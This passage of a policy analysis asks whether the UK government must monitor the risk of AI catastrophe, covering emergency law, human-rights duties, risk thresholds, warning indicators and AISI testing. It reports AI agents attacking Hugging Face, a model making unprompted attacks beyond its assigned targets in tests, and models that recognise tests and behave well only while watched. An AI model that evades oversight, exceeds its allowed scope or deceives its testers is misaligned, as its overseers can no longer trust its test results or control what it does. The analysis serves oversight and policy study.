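The scheme's benefit equals its cost when the probability is 0.1%. The benefit is £7 billion at 1% and £70 billion at 10%. A minister who is confident that the probability is above 0.1% can approve the scheme without deciding whether Hubinger is right.

The 2022 superforecasters' median forecasts, which imply at most a 0.03% chance of extinction by early 2034, would not justify the scheme. But a minister who saw a 90% chance that the risk was 0.03% and a 10% chance that it was 1% would have an overall estimate of about 0.13%, just enough to justify it. The assumption about how well the scheme works deserves as much scrutiny as the probability of extinction. If the scheme removed only one thousandth of the risk, the probability needed to justify it would rise to 1%, and if it made a disaster more likely, no probability would justify it.

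## Does a government have a duty to watch for a disaster it thinks improbable?

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords wrote in 2024, without citing any law, that the government "retains a duty to monitor all eventualities". A duty can be one that ministers owe to Parliament, one that a statute imposes, or one that a citizen could enforce in a human rights court. What the government has to do about AI depends greatly on which kind of duty is meant.

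### What ministers owe Parliament

The committee most likely meant a political duty. Ministers answer to Parliament for the dangers in their area, so peers and MPs can question them and embarrass a minister who was not paying attention, but nobody can sue for that failure.

This works only if ministers give Parliament enough information to judge them. During its inquiry, the committee wrote to the government about its defences against AI-assisted cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. The government listed its programmes but declined to say whether it was expanding them. The committee then asked it to publish a register of AI risks.

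The political duty also sets no minimum level of monitoring. Nobody can watch for every eventuality, and the committee added that monitoring must not distract the government from opportunities and more immediate risks. A minister could claim to meet a duty this vague by funding a large research institute or by assigning one official to follow the news.

### What the Civil Contingencies Act requires

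Britain's main law on emergency planning is the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Section 2 requires listed bodies to "from time to time assess the risk of an emergency occurring" and to keep plans for dealing with one. Cheshire East Council's guide, *Civil Contingencies Act*, explains that the full set of duties falls on "Category 1 responders", such as the emergency services, councils and NHS bodies. Utility companies and transport operators are in Category 2 and mainly have to co-operate and share information.

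The Act defines an emergency by its effects. It covers events and situations that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in some part of the UK, as well as war and terrorism that threaten the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy. A blackout caused by AI would therefore count, just as one caused by a storm would. But a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems might never count, because the Act does not list loss of political control.

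Section 2 sets no minimum probability for the duty to assess a risk, but it gives the duty to bodies that are poorly equipped to assess AI. A fire service, for example, can plan for a week without electricity, but it can't find out whether an AI model behaves differently when it is being tested.

Central government has no equivalent duty. Its arrangements are "non-statutory", according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026). Each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment has a lead department, whose secretary of state answers to Parliament for it. The ministers' duty is therefore only political, whereas American law requires the federal government to assess existential risks.

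This may change. Between July and October 2026 the Cabinet Office consulted on whether to bring central government under the Act, and it promised to respond within twelve weeks of the consultation closing, by 27 December. It considers the present model effective because each risk stays with the department that knows most about it. That argument is good when applied to floods, but weaker for a danger that no department has dealt with before. Even if Parliament extended the duty to ministers, the words "from time to time" would let them decide how often to assess the risks. A court would probably find it easier to fault a government for making no assessment than for making a poor one.

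The Act also contains emergency powers, which no government has ever used. Ministers can make emergency regulations only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and the regulations lapse after 30 days at most. The Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended a review of these powers for the early stages of a serious emergency. A minister who thought an AI disaster was ten years away still could not use them.

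### The right to life

Human rights law does bind central government. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect everyone's right to life by law, and British courts apply it through the Human Rights Act 1998. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) describes two duties. The state must have rules that protect people from dangerous activities, and in some circumstances it must take practical steps to protect people whose lives are at risk.

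The test for when a state must take practical steps to protect someone comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The judges held that the state must act if it knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's crime. They found that the police had not breached Article 2, because there was no point at which the police knew or ought to have known of such a risk. Later judgments add that the state must make a reasonable effort but need not succeed, and that judges must not use hindsight.

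The Court does not always require an identified victim. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger two years before the explosion. *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned a mudslide that hit a town whose protective dam had been damaged the year before. A state institute had asked officials to repair the dam, or at least to set up observation posts that could warn residents, and they had done neither. The Court found a breach of Article 2 in both cases. *Budayeva* is more relevant here because the officials had failed to monitor the danger as well as to repair the dam.

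Through such cases, the Court has developed fairly detailed requirements for dangerous industries. A state must have rules on licensing, operation and supervision that suit the particular activity, have procedures for identifying errors, and inform the public. But the Court leaves the choice of measures largely to governments and does not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on them.

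The European Court of Human Rights considered a more gradual and widespread danger, climate change, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members complained that Switzerland was doing too little to limit global warming. The Court said that Article 2 applies only if there is a "real and imminent" risk, which it described as a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life" that is close enough to the applicant, including in time. It did not decide whether the case met this test. It found against Switzerland under Article 8, which protects private and family life, but rejected the four women's individual complaints because none of them had shown a pressing enough need for personal protection.

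### Would the test cover an AI disaster?

No court appears to have applied these duties to the risk of an AI catastrophe. A guide from the European Court of Human Rights lists situations in which the court has found that states must protect life, including hospitals, railways and deep-sea diving. AI is not on the list. The list is from February 2025 and gives only examples, so it does not rule out a later case or one in a national court.

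A legal claim about human extinction from AI within ten years would probably fail at present. The judges in the Swiss case had decades of climate science, summarised by an international panel, and statistics on heatwave deaths, which the Swiss government did not seriously dispute. They could also measure Switzerland against its commitments under the Paris Agreement. Experts on AI disagree about the risk by a factor of thousands, and no treaty sets a target for reducing it. A judge could reasonably doubt that the threat was "sufficiently ascertainable", and a threat up to ten years away would be hard to call imminent.

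Timing is another obstacle to a claim. Survivors and relatives brought most of the cases above after people had died. Nobody could bring a case after extinction, so any claim would have to come beforehand, and the Court accepts people as victims of a future risk only in exceptional cases. It let the Swiss association bring a claim on its members' behalf, but for reasons specific to climate change.

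A smaller disaster would be much easier to fit into the existing law. Suppose AISI warned ministers that a type of AI agent could disable hospital systems, ministers did nothing, and patients died. That would resemble the Istanbul rubbish tip case. The Court also considers what the state ought to have known, so a state cannot escape responsibility by failing to look. After AISI's letter of 29 November 2026, ministers would find it difficult to argue that nobody had told them about a possible loss of control.

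If a court did find a duty to monitor AI risk, it would probably require the government to assess the risk and publish the results, but leave it a wide choice of what to do next. This would follow the European Court of Human Rights' approach to complex environmental questions. The court expects governments to carry out "appropriate investigations and studies" before they decide such questions, and to give the public access to the conclusions, but it does not expect complete data on every point.

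### The ethical case

Citizens may also have a moral claim on the government that no court would enforce. One argument for it relies on expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would cause. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied this argument to several dangers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), including a physics experiment that some people feared might destroy the Earth. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. If the experiment had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction each year, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, enough to matter when deciding whether the experiment was worthwhile. Posner used that probability only as an illustration, but his point was that a risk should not be ignored just because it is very unlikely.

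In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the general rule that governments should prevent any activity that might be harmful, because prevention creates risks of its own. A ban on a new medicine, for example, protects people from its side effects but leaves their disease untreated. He defends a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes, under which regulators should take a catastrophe's expected harm seriously even when it is unlikely. They may also spend somewhat more than that expected harm to avoid it, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fires. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can be reasonable to concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome, provided this doesn't mean sacrificing too much.

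Another argument for this duty is based on fairness. Most of the public did not choose to be exposed to whatever risk AI creates, unlike people who work on a dangerous site, who have usually chosen to be there and are paid for it. The public also can't inspect an AI company's internal models to find out how large the risk is, but a government can at least demand that information. This argument concerns what the state owes each person, so it does not depend on how many people would die.

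### Can small probabilities take over?

Multiplying probability by harm can lead to strange results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks a man to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to use magic powers to repay him many times over. The man thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can always raise his offer until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. A government that reasoned this way would spend its budget on whichever disaster someone claimed would do the most harm, however improbable it was.

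Whether extinction risk has this problem depends partly on whose lives we count. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected toll of eight deaths, too few to dominate a government's budget. Some philosophers also count the people who would otherwise live in the future. If there could be ten thousand trillion of them, the expected toll of the same risk is ten million lives.

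One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million for ordinary human affairs. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) puts his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. The highest of these is 200 billion times the lowest, so probably none of them marks a natural boundary.

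A threshold can also give different answers depending on the period over which the risk is measured. A 1% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 360,000 on any given day. Buffon's rule would let a minister ignore that risk each day for the whole decade, although the ten-year risk is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. A sensible threshold therefore has to apply to the total risk over the period a decision covers.

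A better version of the objection is about the chance that a policy makes a difference. If the risk over ten years is 1% and a monitoring programme removes a thousandth of it, the programme has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the disaster, which is low enough to fail Buffon's test. But people install smoke alarms even though a single alarm has a very small chance of ever saving a life. A government should likewise compare the programme's small chance of success with its cost rather than treat that chance as zero.

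### The risks Britain already regulates

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out how much risk people should bear from factories, chemical plants and power stations. It treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have it imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", and one above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers. It calls an annual risk below one in a million "broadly acceptable" for both groups.

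A 1% risk of extinction over ten years averages about 1 in 1,000 a year for every person in the country, ten times the limit for the public. The table makes the same comparison for other estimates, assuming the risk is constant over the period.

| Estimate of the risk that AI kills everyone | Average risk per year | Compared with HSE's public limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner: about one in three within ten years | 1 in 25 | 400 times as high |
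| Evan Hubinger: above 10% within ten years | At least 1 in 95 | At least 105 times as high |
| Illustration: 1% within ten years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times as high |
| AI experts in 2022: about 0.2% by early 2034 (interpolated) | 1 in 5,700 | Nearly twice as high |
| Superforecasters in 2022: at most 0.03% by early 2034 | At most 1 in 38,000 | At most about a quarter |
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.0001% by 2030 | 1 in 8 million | About 1/800 |

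HSE did not design its limits for this purpose. It calls them guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and bases them on experience with industrial hazards, for which engineers often have accident records, whereas the AI figures are personal judgements. The limits also cover only death, so they do not apply to a future in which people survive under the permanent control of AI. HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite", because most industries are far safer than the limits require and public concern often forces action first.

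The comparison still shows that the small-probability objection is weak against an estimate of 1% over ten years, since no British regulator would call a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year too small to consider. The objection is much stronger against the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million by 2030, which is below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. A forecaster who believes that estimate needs some other reason to worry about the risk, such as the number of people who could die or the future generations who would never be born.

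Most of the dispute lies between these extremes. HSE tolerates risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year only if they have been properly assessed, are kept as low as is reasonably practicable, and are reviewed periodically. Where evidence is lacking, it asks for the best available scientific advice. By this standard, even a 0.03% risk of extinction by 2034 would need watching. A government would have no such duty only if it were confident that the risk was below about 0.001% over ten years, and even then not always. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, but HSE continued to enforce gas safety rules because some landlords were skipping cheap checks and putting their tenants in danger.

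An average can also hide a growing risk, as it can in the National Risk Register. If a 1% risk over ten years comes from an annual risk that doubles every year, the annual risk stays under HSE's limit for the public for four years and reaches about 1 in 200 in the tenth. A government that checked only at the start would see no unacceptable risk.

HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people. It considers an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. One way to extend this to larger disasters is to lower the permitted probability in proportion to the number of deaths. For 70 million deaths, roughly everyone in Britain, the limit would then be 1 in 7 billion a year. Nobody could show that AI research, or many other kinds of research, met such a standard. The objection about tiny probabilities holds for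 this rule, but a government doesn't need the rule to justify keeping watch. HSE's limit on individual risk is enough if the probability of disaster is 1%, and its conditions for tolerating a risk are enough even if the probability is well below that.

### Preparing for the wrong disaster

Governments have a poor record of preparing for rare disasters, even ones they know about. Pandemic influenza had been near the top of the UK government's list of risks for years before Covid-19, and many people thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's main plan, which dated from 2011, dealt with influenza and included too little on how to stop a disease from spreading.

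Part of the problem was that the government relied on one worst-case scenario for each type of disease. The 2017 National Risk Register assumed that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people in Britain. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. Officials would have satisfied a simple duty to assess the risk, but they had not asked what would happen if the disease behaved differently from their scenario. A government that monitored AI only for help with bioweapons could make the same mistake about a loss of control.

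A different House of Lords committee had reached similar conclusions in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021. It criticised the government's risk assessment as too secretive and too focused on separate, short-term risks. It wanted the country to become more resilient in general, because nobody can predict every crisis. Just over two years later, the Communications and Digital Committee worried that the government was paying too much attention to far-off AI risks. Both committees could be right, because a government may neglect extreme risks in general and still overreact to one that is in the news.

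Politicians have little incentive to correct the neglect. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in ten years and the risk is constant, its chance of happening during a five-year parliament is about 0.5%. So a minister who ignores it will almost certainly look sensible, while one who spends money on it will usually have nothing to show voters. A legal duty would give officials a reason to keep watching for it whoever was in office.

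### An alarm that came to nothing

Acting on a warning can also go wrong. In early 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists thought the virus might be related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

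The pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies around 400 cases.

The government asked two Harvard academics, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had happened. Their 1978 study shows how the warning became stronger as officials passed it on. The original memo described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. The health secretary then told the budget office of evidence that there "will be" a major epidemic, and mentioned a projection of a million American deaths.

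One false alarm does not prove that the decision to act was foolish. A government that responds to every disaster with a 10% chance should expect about nine in ten of its responses to look unnecessary afterwards. Neustadt and Fineberg's more useful criticism is that officials treated making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as one decision. Officials could have produced and stored the vaccine, watched for further cases, and decided in advance how many would justify starting the injections. The virus did not spread after Fort Dix, and each month without an outbreak was a reason to wait.

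## What does monitoring consist of, and what would count as a warning?

In 1976 officials could at least count cases of swine flu. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023 that AI had no equivalent. A case of swine flu had been in the news the day before, and she said she could describe "in very specific detail" how it might become a pandemic. She had no "engineer's description between here and the catastrophic risk" for AI (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

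A warning indicator is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that a risk is rising. To choose one, officials need some idea of how the disaster would come about. To cause a pandemic, a new flu virus has to infect a person, pass to other people and keep spreading, and laboratories and hospitals can detect each step. Unless officials have a similar sequence for AI, they can't tell whether a model's improvement at finding software flaws is a step towards disaster or a better product for security companies.

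McLean also wanted measurements that other scientists could reproduce, and said the field did not yet have a tradition of producing them. OpenAI told the House of Lords committee that scientific measurement of the risks was "still nascent".

The committee wanted AISI to supply the missing indicators. According to DataGuidance's *Government issues response to Communication and Digital Committee report on LLMs* (2024), the government's May 2024 response largely agreed with the committee's advice and pointed to AISI and a new Central AI Risk Function. Six months later, a peer in the House of Lords debate still quoted the finding that no indicators existed, and was not reassured by the committee's advice against panic.

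The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published a lot about what AI systems can do, but it does not appear to have published a set of indicators with levels that would count as a warning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, comes closest. It combines results from more than 30 models to show how fast their abilities are growing, but it does not specify the point at which a minister should act. The news site DIGIT notes that AISI did not intend the report to make policy recommendations.

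AISI's directors warned in their November 2026 letter that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which cites Politico. Such signs would still be useful if the process took a year, but much less so if it took a month.

### How reliable a warning has to be

Suppose the chance of a disaster in a given year is 1%, and an indicator goes off in 90% of the years in which a disaster is coming and in 5% of other years. If it goes off, the chance of disaster rises to about 15%. Most alarms would still be false, as the one in 1976 was, but a fifteenfold increase could justify expensive precautions. If it doesn't go off, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

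If the indicator detects only half of coming disasters, an alarm still raises the chance of disaster to about 9%, but silence lowers it only to about 0.5%. Missed disasters therefore weaken the reassurance from silence more than they weaken the warning from an alarm. This matters for AI because most of the results governments have to interpret are reassuring, and a model may pass its tests because they missed something.

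### Testing models and following the trend

AISI says its purpose is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and calls itself the world's largest government team in this field (AI Security Institute). Its staff test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as carry out a cyber attack, and whether users can get round its safeguards. Developers can then fix some of the weaknesses before release. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from its American counterpart.

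Repeated tests also show how quickly abilities are changing. AISI, for example, has found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete is doubling ever faster. A single test cannot measure the rate of change, so a gap in the series is a serious loss even if all the other tests are good.

The American centre has about $10 million a year. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) puts that at roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer had earlier reported that AISI had almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. According to 10 Downing Street, Britain's latest Budget adds £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement doesn't specify how much of this AISI will get.

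The American centre's budget has not changed for three years. A bill before Congress would double it to $20 million. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He withdrew an amendment proposing that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more money, partly because the experts it wants can earn much more at AI companies.

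The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher four days after he started, and his successor resigned within months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. That would leave an already small centre with fewer experienced people.

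Countries can compare their results only if they test in similar ways. Britain became the co-ordinator of a network of government testing bodies in December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Japan but not China. The network could therefore agree on a danger level without any commitment from China, the second-largest developer of advanced AI.

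### Incident reports and inspections

Monitoring includes testing what a model can do under chosen conditions and collecting reports of incidents that happen outside those conditions. European and American lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report such incidents.

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's accompanying voluntary code sets reporting deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical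 infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which partly addresses AISI's worry about secret internal use. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

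The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadlines. Under the California law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so the attack doesn't meet that definition. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the July attack fits that description. But an early warning system most needs to cover incidents in which nobody was hurt, because those come while there is still time to fix the problem.

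A reporting deadline also starts only when someone notices the incident. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and no reporting law would have shortened that week. A rule requiring developers to keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do, and to review them daily, might have helped more.

In Britain, the planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and IT providers, to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. The government has promised only to review whether the bill should cover its own services, even though the Department for Work and Pensions was the victim of November's attack. Most of the information would also come from the organisations under attack. A hospital can report that its computers have failed, but it may not know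 that an AI agent escaped from a developer's test.

Inspection goes further than reporting because outsiders choose what to look at. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff in the autumn of 2026 came close to this, but the arrangement was voluntary and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence before publication. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies that signed September's White House accord promised to work with "independent auditors", but that promise is also voluntary.

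Congress already has a stronger tool in hearings, which the president cannot veto. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests using them to question company staff under oath. Members could ask which models the companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left any embarrassing safety results unpublished.

Inspectors have to understand what they find. McLean told the Lords committee that regulators needed more money and skills, and wanted staff to move between regulators and the companies they oversee. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, pointed out that this could make regulators too sympathetic to the industry. McLean accepted the danger but thought the shortage of expertise was serious enough to justify taking that risk and managing it.

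### Thresholds that require action

AI developers have written the most detailed indicators so far, called capability thresholds. Each one describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous and what the company must do when a model reaches it. Deciding this beforehand makes it harder for the company to explain away a worrying result when a valuable product is nearly ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Models at either level need strong safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do damage from inside the company.

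OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI declared on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

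The threshold led OpenAI to tighten its controls when it could no longer rule the danger out, without waiting for proof, which is sensible when a mistake could do great harm. But the highest level on the scale did not prevent a release two days later. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it, and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Because the scale has no higher level, a future model could be much better at hacking than Astra without triggering anything new.

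AISI tested Astra before its release, according to LBC. In full simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra made unprompted attacks on software suppliers outside its assigned targets in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public learned of these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. The test worked as a warning to OpenAI and the British government, but other organisations could not use it to prepare for the launch.

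Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to measure because it depends on how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the related problem of distinguishing recursive self-improvement from ordinary AI development. On 30 November 2026, weeks after Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV. The delay is short, but it shows that a leading company can choose to slow down.

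Governments could set thresholds of their own, covering every developer. The table gives some illustrations, not any government's policy.

| Sign | Who would probably see it first | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A model guides novices through most of the laboratory work for a dangerous pathogen | Government testers | Restrict access to the model and tighten checks on orders of genetic material |
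| AI agents keep running on outside computers after their developer tries to stop them | The developer or network operators | Report within a day and suspend use of the model |
| AI doubles the pace of research and people no longer check most of its work | Inspectors at the company | Delay larger training runs until the checks catch up |
| A model hides an ability when it recognises a test | Testers with access to its internal workings | Treat earlier reassuring results as unreliable and test again |

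Each response is more limited than a general ban, and officials could reverse most of them if the warning proved false. The attack on Hugging Face would not have counted as the second sign, because OpenAI regained control of its agents.

### Getting a finding to someone who can act

AISI has no regulatory powers, but its warnings can reach the top of the British government very quickly. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Burnham read parts of the directors' letter to MPs the day after it was dated.

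Burnham has also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Britain's emergency planning gives each risk to one department, but an AI disaster could involve hospitals, power stations and the armed forces at once, and the committee could help solve that problem. It is responsible for promoting the opportunities of AI as well as managing it safely, so it may have to weigh a warning against the economic plans it is promoting. It can direct departments to prepare, but it has no legal power of its own to stop an American company from training a model.

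The United States shows what can happen when a government wants to act but lacks a suitable power. An executive order of June 2026 gave the government no way to stop a model's release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The administration then used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thought the controls "very poorly suited" to their purpose, because they stopped allied governments from using the models for cyber defence. The American testing centre seems to have examined the model only days before the freeze, and Transformer reports that its findings had little influence on the decision.

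Burnham wants international rules too. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and he hopes its members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would rest on four commitments:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
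- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's voluntary drafts will cover the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. These three subjects describe most of a monitoring system.

The G20 includes China, which the testing network does not. But it also includes the United States, whose president has rejected international guardrails. An agreement without the United States would achieve little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. The timing is also a problem. Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and AISI's directors think AI research could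 accelerate considerably before then. Burnham accepts that the world needs to move faster than that, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

### What the monitors may miss

Access to models in Britain depends on developers' goodwill. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first letting AISI test it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, though TNW had not verified the story. Comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely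 with Anthropic and others.

One missed test is not necessarily dangerous, particularly if American officials tested the model well. But a company is most likely to withhold its newest and most capable model, which would make the published trend look slower than the real one. The EU's legal powers reduce this problem but may not remove it. Days after the Mythos 5.1 release, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5.

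Even testers with full access can be misled if a model behaves differently when it is watched. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model would sabotage 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Testers would see sabotage in only 0.5% of runs. If they ran 100 tests, they would have a 61% chance of seeing none, compared with less than 1% if the model could not recognise tests. More tests of the same kind would help, but it would be better to make tests harder to recognise, study the model's internal workings and check its behaviour in real use.

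If a government keeps both its tests and its thresholds secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or the government changed the threshold. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the White House has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release for an assessment of cyber risks, but does not plan to publish the details of its framework, which groups from both the left and the right have asked to see. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, but a government could publish its thresholds without publishing the test questions.

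Even a perfect indicator may give too little time to respond. Suppose officials set an alarm at a quarter of the cyber ability they consider dangerous, measured by the length of task AI can complete. At AISI's earlier rate of one doubling every eight months, they would have 16 months to respond. At one doubling every five months, they would have ten. If testers take up to three months to notice, officials need two months to confirm the result, and new safeguards take six months to introduce, the response could take 11 months. That would leave five months to spare at the earlier rate, but would be a month too long at the faster one. Setting the alarm lower would give officials more time, but also more false alarms.

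### Whether monitoring is enough

Wiblin thinks watching and reporting will not be enough. He wants governments to slow development while models are near human level, so that companies have time to check the models' aims and work. Without that time, he thinks companies will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that have the wrong aims and can hide them. If he is right, monitoring could show only good results until it was too late.

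He sees little chance of a strong American law soon, because Trump could veto one. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats won 56 and at least 250 in November, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and emergency shutdown mechanisms may have wider support. In Britain, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, wants the government to consider making openness a condition of operating in the country, according to ITPro.

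The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows what a safe model looks like. Semafor's columnist compares today's AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation. On this view, tests can give the government early warning of what is coming, but the science can't yet support certifying a model as safe. A regulator that had to approve models now might block useful ones and pass dangerous ones. The columnist concedes, however, that some people fear a permanent loss of control, and that nobody could learn from a mistake of that kind.

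This is a good argument against certifying models as safe, but a weak one against compulsory access, incident reports and inspections, which would give regulators the knowledge the columnist says they lack. The argument is stronger against a power to halt development, because a mistaken halt could delay medicines and defences against hackers.

Parliament could still create such a power before anyone wants to use it, with published thresholds for using it, short time limits and review by a court. Wiblin similarly recommends drafting laws now, because he expects the next serious incident, such as an AI system that disables critical infrastructure or that nobody can fully shut down, to make politicians far more willing to act, while many of those suddenly involved will know little about the subject. Ministers forced to improvise right after such an incident might use whatever power was available,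 as the American government did with export controls.

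## How much is it worth paying, in money and in forgone growth?

A government can run a testing institute for tens of millions of pounds a year. Slowing AI down could cost far more, because people would wait longer for new medicines, higher wages and better public services. The risk may therefore be large enough to justify monitoring AI but much too small to justify slowing it down.

### What watching is worth to Britain

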